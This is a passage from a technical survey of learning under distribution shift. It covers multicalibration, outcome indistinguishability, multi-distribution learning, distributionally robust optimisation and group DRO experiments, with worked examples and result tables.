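Correcting one group can spoil another that overlaps it, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the process must end. They track the mean squared distance between the predictions p(x) and the true probabilities p*(x). Suppose the predictions in a group that makes up a fraction q of inputs are too low by δ on average. As in the calibration argument for optimal estimators, adding δ to them lowers the distance by qδ². Moving any values outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest endpoint can only lower it further. If every group has a share of at least γ, each correction lowers the distance by more than α²γ. The distance is at most 1/4 at the start, when every prediction is 1/2, and it can't fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(4α²γ) corrections. With α and γ both at 5 percent, the limit is 2,000, regardless of how many groups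 there are or how complicated the true probabilities are. If the algorithm estimates the averages from data, with errors of up to a quarter of α, the limit rises to about 10,700.

For multicalibration, the algorithm also splits each group by predicted value and corrects each part separately. In the four-group example, let the class contain two groups, group D and the whole population. The prediction for every input in D is 60 percent but the rate is 90, so the algorithm raises those predictions by 30 points. Only group C is then still at 60 percent, and its rate is 50, so the algorithm lowers its predictions by 10 points. The squared distance falls from 0.006 to 0.0015 and then to 0. The predictions are right in every group, so the average is also right under the test shares.

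With the same two groups and a tolerance of 2 points, multiaccuracy would stop after the first correction. The average prediction in training would then be 27.5 percent and the true rate 26 percent, which is within the tolerance. Under the test shares, the predictor would be 2 points too high, compared with 10 points too low before.

Splitting the groups can require many corrections in the worst case. With α and γ both set to 5 percent and predictions sorted into intervals 5 points wide, the bound is 12.8 million corrections, because some parts are very small and correcting them reduces the distance very little. Still, the final predictor is only a starting value and a list of corrections. If a circuit with s gates can decide membership in each group, a circuit of size proportional to s/(α⁴γ) can compute a multicalibrated predictor.

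Multicalibration also needs more data than multiaccuracy. For multiaccuracy, the groups are fixed in advance, so one sample of about log|C|/(α²γ) examples is enough for all the checks. For multicalibration, the parts depend on the current predictions, which depend on earlier answers from the same data, so the algorithm could fit chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence on any answer. Their bound is about log|C|/(α^(11/2) γ^(3/2)) examples. When α and γ are both 0.05, the factor multiplying log|C| is 8,000 for multiaccuracy and about 1.3 billion for multicalibration, ignoring constants.

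### Telling predictions from real outcomes

We can also judge a predictor by using it to generate fake outcomes and checking whether a class of tests can tell them from real ones. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a test as an algorithm A that receives an input x and an outcome and either accepts (outputs 1) or rejects (outputs 0). The outcome is either the real one or a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability p(x), the predictor's prediction for x. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in the class, the probability of accepting differs by at most ε between the two cases.

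The two cases differ only in how likely the outcome 1 is for each input, so the gap between the acceptance probabilities is

E[(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)) · (y − p(x))].

This is the multiaccuracy condition with c(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0). Dwork and colleagues describe stronger versions by imagining a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival:

1. **No access:** the board sees patients' records and outcomes, but not the predictions. This version is equivalent to multiaccuracy for a closely related class.
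2. **Sample access:** the board also sees the program's prediction for each patient in the sample. This is equivalent to multicalibration in the same sense.
3. **Oracle access:** the board can run the program on any record, including those of patients outside the sample.
4. **Code access:** the board can read the program itself.

If the tests are circuits of size s, some predictor of size proportional to s/ε² passes them all at the first two levels. At the third level, the construction needs size s · q^(O(1/ε²)), where q is the number of times a test may run the program. With q = 10, ε = 0.1 and the constant in the exponent set to 1, that is s · 10^100. Dwork and colleagues show that, under plausible assumptions in complexity theory, no construction can keep the size polynomial in s and 1/ε at the top two levels. Tests that run the program can therefore be much harder to pass than tests on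 past predictions. Dwork and colleagues take this as support for letting auditors run risk-prediction programs that courts use.

The basic idea predates the work on fairness. In *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008) considered distributions in which no n-bit string is more than 2^k times as likely as under the uniform distribution. They proved that for every such distribution, there is an efficiently samplable one that small circuits can't distinguish from it. More generally, they showed that every function g with values between 0 and 1, however hard to compute, has an efficient "simulator" h, such that every circuit of a fixed polynomial size has nearly the same correlation with h as with g. The simulator is a multiaccurate predictor for g, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit the multiaccuracy algorithm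 to this work.

A simulator of this kind is larger than the circuits it fools, so a slightly larger circuit might distinguish it from the function it simulates. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that every randomised yes-or-no function also has a polynomial-size simulator that fools even polynomially larger circuits, as long as ε is constant. The size at which this happens depends on the function but stays below a single bound for all functions. This is closer to an optimal estimator, though a constant ε is a weaker guarantee than one that shrinks to zero.

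The choice of tests also determines which mistakes count. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, consider a self-driving car that must detect obstructions on the road. An error rate of 1 percent could mean that the car sometimes mistakes leaves for an obstacle, or that it misses every parked vehicle, if parked vehicles appear in less than 1 percent of images. A test restricted to large obstructions would distinguish the two cases. Passing a few such tests may also take fewer examples than achieving a very low overall error. When nothing is known about the true probabilities, the number of examples needed depends on the fat-shattering dimension of the tests, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. Knowing that the true probabilities belong to a given class can greatly reduce this number, but in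 PAC learning the number depends on the VC dimension with or without such knowledge.

### Right averages in an unknown population

Suppose researchers know the outcomes in one population and want the average outcome in another, for which they have only unlabelled records. The standard method, propensity score reweighting, fits a model of how likely each record is to come from one population rather than the other. The researchers use this model to estimate the density ratio between the populations, then weight the known outcomes by that ratio. They must fit a new model for each target population.

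Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, show that one multiaccurate predictor can replace all these models. Write W(x) for the density ratio between the target distribution Q and the training distribution P. Under covariate shift, the error in the average prediction is

E_Q[y − p(x)] = E_P[W(x)(y − p(x))].

If W were in C, multiaccuracy would keep the right-hand side between −α and α. Suppose instead that C contains a function c whose mean distance from W under P is Δ. Since |y − p(x)| is at most 1, replacing W with c changes the mean by at most Δ, so the error is at most α + Δ. Weighting the known outcomes by c can also produce an error of up to Δ. The predictor is therefore competitive with reweighting, and training it requires no data from the target.

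In the four-group example, the ratio is 1.33 for group C and 8 for group D. The formula therefore gives the original predictor an error of 0.15 × 1.33 × (−0.1) + 0.05 × 8 × 0.3 = 0.10, which matches the 10 points found earlier. If all four groups are used as tests, with a tolerance of 0.001 for each, the error under the test shares is at most 0.001 × (0.4 + 0.67 + 1.33 + 8), or about 1 point. Like the density-ratio bound, this guarantee does not help with groups that are common in the target but very rare or absent in training.

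Kim and colleagues tried this on two American health surveys linked to death records. They trained on 20,050 adults from one survey, NHANES, and estimated what share of 19,738 people in the other, NHIS, died within 15 years. Their baseline was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They then corrected it with an algorithm called MCBoost, which used a form of linear regression to look for violations in the NHANES data. The table shows some of the errors in percentage points, where positive numbers are overestimates.

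| Group | True rate in target | NHANES average | Reweighting | Random forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57% | 10.10 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Women | 16.48% | 8.63 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Age 18 to 24 | 2.23% | 1.57 | 0.00 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Age 65 to 69 | 45.52% | 3.09 | −4.23 | −3.52 | −1.99 |
| Age 75 and over | 86.25% | 4.22 | 3.53 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
| Hispanic | 10.18% | 8.20 | 1.73 | 2.91 | 1.55 |

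The correction reduced the random forest's error in all 12 demographic groups except people aged 75 and over. Kim and colleagues also tried reweighting with a separate model for each group. The corrected forest was more accurate than the better of the two reweighting methods in six of the 12 groups. Its estimate for the youngest adults was still almost 80 percent too high.

A second experiment tested more extreme shifts, using Pew Research Center data on whether people had voted in the 2014 midterm election. Kim and colleagues estimated how 31,319 online volunteers differed from a reference sample of 20,000, then exaggerated the difference by raising the estimated ratios to increasing powers. Reweighting stayed nearly unbiased, but its estimates varied widely. Correction by linear regression kept errors low. Correction by decision trees worked when a decision tree also described the shift,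 but left considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic model. This fits the theorem, whose guarantee depends on how close the ratio is to the class of tests.

Universal adaptability concerns averages, and a predictor can get the average right while being wrong about every individual. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, prove a stronger result for multicalibration. If the class is rich enough, a multicalibrated predictor has squared error within 3γ of the best possible under every target distribution in a given set, where γ is here a chosen margin. But for this result to guarantee an error within 0.03 of the best, a predictor with 10 possible outputs must have a squared calibration error of at most about 4 × 10^(−17) on every test.

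### One predictor for many losses

People use the same forecast for different decisions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and being caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. Carrying an umbrella then minimizes expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 10 percent. If the forecast is calibrated, no other rule based only on the forecast has a lower expected loss than applying this threshold. Someone planning a garden party can apply a different threshold to the same forecast.

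A rule that uses other information may still do better. In the four-group example, suppose that acting on a negative case incurs a loss of 3 and failing to act on a positive one incurs a loss of 1, so acting is better only when the probability of a positive is above 75 percent. The original predictor never outputs more than 60 percent, so its user never acts and incurs an average loss of 0.9 per input in group D. The rule "act in group D" reduces that loss to 0.3. After the multicalibration algorithm corrects the predictor, its user also acts in group D. A user with a threshold of 55 percent benefits too, because the original predictor would have led them to act in group C, where the rate is only 50 percent.

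An omnipredictor works for a whole family of losses. For each loss, a user who chooses the action that would be best if the predictions were true must do nearly as well as the best rule in C. Gopalan and Hu describe a 2022 result that multicalibration for C is enough to guarantee this. Any rule in C that chooses between two actions divides the inputs with prediction v into two parts. By multicalibration, the outcome has a rate of about v in both parts, so the best action for a rate of v is the best in both, and the rule can't improve on it. An ordinary agnostic learner needs the loss before training, but a multicalibrated predictor can serve a user whose loss becomes known only later.

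### The cost of rich test classes

All these guarantees get stronger as the class of tests grows, but the algorithm has to find a violated test in each round. Checking the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number. This is feasible for a few million groups, but not for every group that a 1,000-gate circuit can define.

We can search faster by treating the search as a learning problem. If we label each training input with its error, y − p(x), a violated test is a function in C that correlates with the labels. Whenever some function in C has a correlation of at least ρ with the labels, a weak agnostic learner finds a function, not necessarily in C, with a correlation of at least some smaller τ. Adding a suitable multiple of that function to the predictor reduces the squared distance, and the argument that bounds the number of rounds still holds.

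Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this requirement is unavoidable, because any efficient algorithm for multicalibration can be turned into an efficient weak agnostic learner for the same class. Agnostic learning appears to be hard even for simple classes such as linear classifiers, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for rich classes of tests in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is a constant t > 0 such that multicalibration takes time at least of order |C|^t in the worst case. In practice, programs such as MCBoost fit a simple regression to the errors and stop when it detects no violation, so a predictor that passes may still have violations that the regression missed.

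### When the answers change

Universal adaptability assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Suppose the rate in group D falls from 90 to 50 percent after training. The corrected predictor passed every training test, but group D makes up 40 percent of the test distribution, so the predictor's average there is now 0.4 × 40 = 16 points too high. No test that uses only the inputs can reveal this error in advance.

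Wu and colleagues propose tests whose weights depend on both the input and the outcome. If the weight is Q(x, y)/P(x, y), where P is the training distribution, weighted averages under P equal ordinary averages under Q, even when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. A predictor that passes these tests for every Q in a set has a squared calibration error of at most α under each of them. Relabelling its outputs, such as replacing every 60 percent with 70 percent, can therefore lower its squared error under any of these distributions by at most 2√α, which is 0.02 when α = 0.0001. A predictor that uses the inputs differently may still have a much lower error.

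The true probabilities always pass ordinary tests, but there may be no predictor that passes these new ones. If the inputs keep their frequencies and every label flips, the overall rate in the four-group example goes from 26 to 74 percent. A predictor's average output is the same in both cases, so it can't be calibrated in both. The method therefore works only if some relation between inputs and labels stays the same. For instance, a symptom might carry the same risk at every hospital, while the make of the scanner is linked to the disease only at hospitals that send their sickest patients to a particular machine. A predictor based on the symptom alone can be calibrated at all of them. Wu and colleagues prove that passing their tests is equivalent to relying only on such stable relations, a goal that other researchers call invariance. They report that their algorithm outperformed earlier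 methods in predicting poverty, personal income and power consumption under concept shift. However, choosing the weights requires data from several environments or some other idea of which changes to expect.

### What the correction adds to ordinary training

Each correction lowers the squared error, so minimising squared error already favours predictors that pass the tests. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the corrected predictor is also more complex than the original. If a family of networks is large enough to include every corrected version of its members, a network with the lowest squared error in the family can't fail a test by much, because correcting it would produce a network in the family with a lower error.

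Experiments suggest that standard calibration methods are sometimes enough. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), Hansen, Devic and colleagues compared two ways of using a dataset on several benchmark tasks in *When is multicalibration post-processing necessary?* (2024). One used a standard calibration method such as isotonic regression, which replaces a model's outputs with observed frequencies while preserving their order. The other set aside part of the data for a multicalibration algorithm to use after training. For some tasks and classes of tests, the standard method gave better multicalibration. The 2026 paper also notes a practical difficulty, that multicalibration algorithms have to round predictions to a limited set of values at every iteration.

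A predictor with low overall error can still have large average errors within groups. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) simulated data with five continuous features and two group labels, and compared random forests with linear regression over 50 repetitions. The forests often had lower squared error but larger average errors within groups. Linear regression has an advantage here because its errors on the training data average to zero in every group whose label is among its features. When Ye and Li removed the group labels from the features, the linear model's errors within groups grew.

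Ye and Li also find that correcting a predictor for too many rounds can raise its error on new data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had proved that a predictor can be multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, but their theorem requires enough data to estimate every average well. With less data, later corrections increasingly fit noise, so Ye and Li recommend stopping early. They also show that, in the limit, the corrected predictor passes tests beyond the original class, built from sums of the functions used in the corrections. The guarantee for new populations then also covers those whose density ratios are close to such sums.

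## The worst case over a known set of distributions

A multicalibrated predictor works in a new population if that population's density ratio is close to some test in the class. A more direct approach is to specify the distributions that a predictor might meet and choose the predictor that does best under the worst of them. Let U be the set of distributions and L(h, D) the expected loss of predictor h under D. The minimax predictor is the member h of a given class with the smallest value of

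max L(h, D), taken over all D in U.

A fixed predictor can do well under every possible distribution only if it is always right, so researchers use smaller sets, usually a finite list or all distributions within a stated distance of the training distribution.

### A finite list

In multi-distribution learning, a learner can draw labelled examples from each of k distributions, such as the patients of k hospitals. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) states the goal as in agnostic learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a predictor whose largest loss over the k distributions is at most ε above the smallest that any predictor in the class achieves.

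In the four-group example, the original classifier errs on 1, 2, 4 and 30 percent of groups A to D. Suppose a second classifier errs on 8, 8, 9 and 10 percent. Its training error is 8.25 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for the original, so ordinary training would select the original. But the second classifier's worst group error is 10 percent instead of 30, so it is better by the minimax criterion.

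The 10 percent limit also holds for every mixture of the four groups, because the error under a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' errors. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact in group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). This method trains a model to minimise its largest loss over a list of groups, which guards against any change in the groups' shares.

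### All distributions within a stated distance

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means minimising the worst loss over a set of distributions. The set is often a "ball" around the training distribution P. One common choice is every distribution Q whose density ratio to P never exceeds B.

For a fixed predictor, the worst Q in this ball assigns the maximum allowed probability, B · P(x), to inputs in order of decreasing loss until the total reaches 1. These inputs make up the worst 1/B of the training distribution, so the worst-case loss is the average loss over them. Financial mathematicians call this average the conditional value-at-risk.

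Suppose one predictor has a squared error of 0.10 on every input, while another has 0.02 on nine tenths of inputs and 0.50 on the rest. The second has a lower average error, 0.068. With B = 5, only the worst fifth of inputs matters. The second predictor's error is 0.50 on half of that fifth and 0.02 on the other half, so its worst-case error is 0.26. The first predictor's is 0.10, so it is better in the worst case.

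A learner can minimise this quantity without ranking the inputs. Write ℓ for the loss on an input. For any number β,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ β + E_Q[max(0, ℓ − β)] ≤ β + B · E_P[max(0, ℓ − β)].

If β is the loss that separates the worst 1/B of inputs under P from the rest, both inequalities become equalities for the worst Q. The worst-case loss is therefore the smallest value of the right-hand side over all β. The only average in that expression is under P, so we can estimate it from ordinary training examples.

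The method adds nothing for 0-1 error. As long as B times the training error is below 100 percent, the worst fraction contains all the mistakes, and the worst-case error is exactly B times the training error. The predictor with the lowest training error is then also the minimax predictor.

The worst case also depends on whether Q may reweight inputs alone or pairs of inputs and outcomes. If every input has a 30 percent chance of outcome 1, a ball over pairs with B = 2 includes a distribution where that chance is 60 percent, which is a concept shift. The worst fraction then consists largely of cases whose loss was high only by chance. Restricting Q to changes in the inputs avoids this, but the learner must then rank inputs by their expected loss, which one outcome per input is not enough to determine. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under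 Distribution Shift*, note that the convenient formulas mostly apply to balls over pairs.

Other balls use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Such a ball can include distributions with inputs that never occur in training, provided those inputs are close to ones that do.

### Training as a repeated game

For a finite list, learning algorithms treat the minimax problem as a game between two procedures. One sets a weight for each distribution, and the other finds a predictor that does well on the weighted mixture. Zhang and colleagues use this scheme:

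1. Give all k distributions equal weight.
2. Find a predictor with nearly the lowest loss on the current mixture.
3. Estimate its loss ℓ_i on each distribution i.
4. Multiply each weight by e^(ηℓ_i), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. This rule is known as Hedge.
5. Return to step 2. After T rounds, output a random choice among the T predictors found so far.

With two equally weighted distributions, losses of 10 and 50 percent, and η = 1, the new weights are about 40 and 60 percent. The second distribution will therefore count more in choosing the next predictor.

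The scheme works because of a known property of Hedge. After about (log k)/ε² rounds, the average loss on the weighted mixtures is at most ε below the average loss on whichever single distribution turned out hardest. Let h_t be the predictor and w_t the mixture in round t, and let h* be the minimax predictor. Then for every distribution D_i in the list,

average of L(h_t, D_i) ≤ average of L(h_t, w_t) + ε ≤ average of L(h*, w_t) + ε ≤ max L(h*, D_j) + ε.

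The second step holds because h_t is the best predictor for w_t, and the third because the loss on a mixture can't exceed the largest loss on its parts. (Small errors in step 2 and in the estimates add to ε.)

The final random choice can greatly reduce the worst-case error. Suppose one predictor has error rates of 0 and 40 percent on two distributions, and another has 40 and 0 percent. Choosing between them by coin flip gives an expected error of 20 percent on both. A majority vote of the T predictors is a deterministic alternative. When the vote is wrong on an input, at least half of the predictors are wrong there, so the vote's error is at most twice that of the random choice. Requiring a single deterministic member of the original class can increase the number of examples needed. Zhang and colleagues show that it takes on the order of dk/ε² examples in some cases, where d is the VC dimension.

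The constants in the proof are large. For 100 distributions, with ε at 10 percent and δ at 5 percent, the scheme needs about 15 million rounds, each with its own search for a predictor. Sagawa and colleagues replace the full search with one gradient step per batch of examples, scaled by the weights of the groups in the batch. Their method takes less than 5 percent longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

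### Why the cost is d + k and not d times k

Learning one distribution to within ε takes about d/ε² examples in the agnostic setting, so learning each of k distributions separately would take about dk/ε². In *On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022) showed that a learner needs far fewer if it can choose during training which distribution to sample next. For a finite class H, their bound is about (log|H| + k log(k/δ))/ε², so additional distributions add to the number of examples needed instead of multiplying it.

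The saving comes from reusing examples on one side of the game. A single example from the current mixture gives an unbiased estimate of the loss of every predictor in the class, but a new example is needed each round because the mixture changes. Updating the mixture weights requires an example from each of the k distributions, but these examples don't depend on the current mixture, so the algorithm can use them for k rounds. Each side therefore uses about one example per round on average, and the number of rounds grows with log|H| + k log(k/δ).

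Infinite classes of finite VC dimension were harder. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) asked in *Open Problem* whether (d + k)/ε² was achievable for them too. Zhang and colleagues showed within months that it was, and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently came close to the same bound. The table compares the formulas for d = 1,000 and k = 100, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

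| Method | Formula | ε = 10% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | dk/ε² | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 1.1 million | 21 million |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 10 million | 100 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² | 110,000 | 11 million |

Zhang and colleagues save data by reusing examples from earlier rounds. The number of examples they need from each distribution is proportional to the highest weight it has ever had, so the total depends on the sum of these peak weights. The sum would be close to k if every distribution had a weight near 1 at some point, but Hedge changes the weights too slowly for that. A weight needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to rise from 1/8 to 1/4, there are only about (log k)/ε² rounds, and at most eight distributions can have a weight of 1/8 at once. So only about log k distributions can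 ever reach 1/4. A more careful argument covers smaller weights and shows that the whole sum grows only with powers of logarithms.

Sampling on demand is less convenient than collecting all the data at once. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) studies learners that can change their sampling plan only a few times. When some function in the class fits every distribution perfectly, r rounds of sampling require about d · k^(c/r)/ε examples, where c stays between two constants. If c is 1 and k is 100, one round requires 100 times as many examples as learning a single distribution, and two rounds require 10 times as many. In the agnostic case, roughly √k rounds are enough to reach the near-optimal bound.

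A moderate amount of label noise further increases the number of examples needed to learn across several distributions. Suppose the same function in the class is best for every distribution, and it errs on a quarter of each. A learner facing one such distribution needs only about d/ε examples. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that k distributions require a further k/ε², unless learning each one separately takes fewer examples. The learner must in effect check its predictor on every distribution, and distinguishing a 25 percent error from a 26 percent error takes on the order of 10,000 examples per distribution.

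### Worst loss and worst regret

Distributions can also differ in how predictable they are. For example, the unavoidable error might be 30 percent under one distribution and 5 percent under another. A predictor's regret under a distribution is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available predictor achieves there.

| | Error under first | Error under second | Worst error | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
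| Lowest possible | 30% | 5% | | |
| Predictor 1 | 31% | 20% | 31% | 15 points |
| Predictor 2 | 33% | 6% | 33% | 3 points |

Predictor 1 has the lower worst loss, but predictor 2 has the lower worst regret. Choosing by worst loss selects predictor 1, whose loss is 2 points lower than predictor 2's under the first distribution and 14 points higher under the second.

Agarwal and Zhang argue for using regret because the noisiest distribution determines the worst loss. Their example is estimating a mean under squared error, where the only estimates available are 0.3 and 0.6. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The estimate 0.6 has a loss of 0.25 under the first distribution and 0.26 under the second, while 0.3 has losses of 0.04 and 0.29. So 0.6 has the lower worst loss, although 0.25 of its loss under the second distribution is noise that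 no estimate could remove. The worst regret is 0.21 for 0.6 and 0.03 for 0.3.

Minimizing the worst regret also allows faster learning in some cases. For squared error and a convex class, with density ratios of at most B, Agarwal and Zhang's method comes within about B/n of the lowest achievable worst regret after n examples. They show that DRO's worst loss can't approach the lowest achievable worst loss faster than about 1/√n.

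Someone who bears the cost of mistakes may still care about the total number of them, however many were unavoidable. There is also a problem with regret's benchmark, which another example from Agarwal and Zhang brings out. Three predictors have the following losses, with a small constant in the original set here to 0.01:

| | Loss under first | Loss under second | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
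| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| f₂ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Worst regret selects f₂, although f₃ is almost as good under the first distribution and far better under the second. This happens because f₁ sets a benchmark of 0 under the first distribution. Without f₁, the worst regret of f₃ falls to 0.01 while that of f₂ stays at 0.50, so worst regret selects f₃ instead. A predictor that neither criterion would choose can therefore change which one is selected. Worst loss selects f₃ with or without f₁, and Agarwal and Zhang regard that as arguably the right choice here.

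Decision theorists have discussed minimising worst-case loss and minimising worst-case regret since Savage introduced regret in 1951. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) objects that a regret-optimal decision may do worse in the worst scenario than a decision that ignores uncertainty, because it gives up performance there to improve the best scenarios. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) gives an example more favourable to regret, the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing demand. In this problem, minimising worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss lowers regret by much more than it reduces worst-case profit.

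The choice can matter more when the shift is larger. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, find that for very small shifts, DRO and many simpler methods all achieve the best possible rate of regret. For larger shifts, DRO's regret can be worse than necessary by a factor that grows with the number of features, while minimising worst regret still achieves the best rate.

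Minimizing regret also requires more data, because the learner has to find out how low the error can go under each distribution. In the noisy-label setting of Hanashiro and colleagues, this adds at least on the order of k√d/ε examples.

### Group-robust neural networks

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on tasks where a misleading feature usually agrees with the label. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can do well on average by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the rare group is blond men. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the rare examples are pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction. The table gives the worst group's test accuracy in percent.

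| Dataset | Ordinary, standard settings | Group DRO, standard settings | Ordinary, tuned | Fixed weights, tuned | Group DRO, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. The networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, were large enough to fit nearly every training example. A network with zero loss on the training data has zero loss in every training group, so it minimises both the average and the worst-group loss. Changing the group weights then has no effect, and the network fails on new images of waterbirds on land because it has only memorised the training examples.

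In some linear models, the weights have no effect on the final model. Suppose a model has more features than training examples, and gradient descent fits it starting with all coefficients at zero. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the coefficients are always a linear combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly, so training ends at the same model whatever positive weights the examples have.

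Regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, restores the trade-off between groups. Sagawa and colleagues used either a strong penalty on large coefficients or early stopping. With the strong penalty, ordinary training sacrificed accuracy on the rare group, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3 percent, while group DRO reached 84.6 percent. Its accuracy on the smallest group was still 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, gave small groups more weight and raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5 percent. The tuned versions of group DRO in the table were 1.4 to 3.5 points less accurate on average than ordinary training.

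The fixed weights in the table are inversely proportional to group size. For convex losses, some choice of fixed weights always gives the minimax model, though finding those weights can be as hard as running DRO. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example in which the minimax model has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a model with a worst loss of 1.0.

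Haghtalab and colleagues questioned whether strong regularisation was necessary. Their version of group DRO draws more examples from the groups with high weight, whereas the original multiplies the losses of a uniform sample by the group weights. Under standard settings, their version reached 86.4 percent on Waterbirds, 88.9 percent on CelebA and 70.3 percent on MultiNLI. With early stopping on MultiNLI, it fell to 43.1 percent, compared with 77.7 percent for the original.

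In later comparisons, group DRO has a modest advantage over simpler methods, with exceptions. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists it 3.8 to 8.1 points ahead of fixed group weights on the same three datasets, but its group DRO figures match those from 2019, so this isn't an independent replication. On a fourth dataset, CivilComments, fixed weights score 72.0 and group DRO 70.0, a difference within the reported uncertainty. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) finds that giving rare groups more weight, or sampling them more often, can make worst-group accuracy collapse during training. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) attributes a similar collapse to overfitting, because the network sees the same few rare examples repeatedly.

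A faster alternative is to train a network normally and then retrain only its last layer on a small subset with equal numbers from each group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that group DRO generally corrected more errors than this method but took longer to train. On one artificial dataset, group DRO still misclassified about half of the minority examples and lost some accuracy on the majority. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tests standard DRO on labelling text with codes and sub-codes. Standard DRO lowered the average group loss, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 2.11 points below ordinary fine-tuning for codes and 1.35 points below for sub-codes. The paper's own, more stable reweighting gained 1.13 points on both.

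Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example. *FairDropout* (2025) notes that these labels are prohibitively expensive for large datasets, because assigning them requires knowledge of the task.

### Outside the set

The minimax guarantee covers only the distributions in U, which for a finite list means the listed distributions and their mixtures. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) notes that no mixture is harder than the hardest listed distribution. The second classifier's 10 percent limit, like the earlier bound based on group shares, no longer holds if a fifth group appears or if the mix of inputs within a group changes. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO can keep its worst-group accuracy high when the chosen groups are somewhat inaccurate, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

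A ball allows for changes that nobody listed, but it also includes many that will never happen. Group D makes up 5 percent of training inputs, so a distribution that contains only group D has a density ratio of 20. In the ball with B = 20, the original classifier's worst error is 20 × 3.2 = 64 percent, more than twice its worst error in any of the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues warn that training against such a ball can produce an overly pessimistic model, fitted to implausible distributions. A smaller ball would leave out the case where every input comes from group D, and we cannot tell from the training data which B is right. However large B is, no distribution in the ball gives positive probability to an input whose probability in training was zero.

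## Unknown test distributions and the option to abstain

The minimax predictor depends on a set of distributions that someone has to choose in advance. Often, though, the test inputs are available before their labels. For example, a hospital predicting five-year survival has its patients' records from the first day but must wait five years for the outcomes. In this setting, called unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner gets labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q. The learner can use the unlabelled inputs to find where the training data don't help it predict, and abstain there if it is allowed to.

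### Bounding the test error without test labels

A classical bound splits the test error of a predictor h into three terms. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives it in this form:

error of h under Q ≤ error of h under P + disc + λ.

The best joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single function in a concept class F achieves. The discrepancy, disc, is the largest value over all f in F of

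Q[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − P[h(x) ≠ f(x)],

where Q[...] and P[...] are probabilities under the two distributions.

To prove the bound, let f be the function with the best joint error. If h is wrong on a test input, then either f is wrong there too or h disagrees with f. The probability that h and f disagree is at most disc higher under Q than under P, and under P they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The test error of h is therefore at most its training error plus disc plus λ, where λ is the sum of f's training and test errors.

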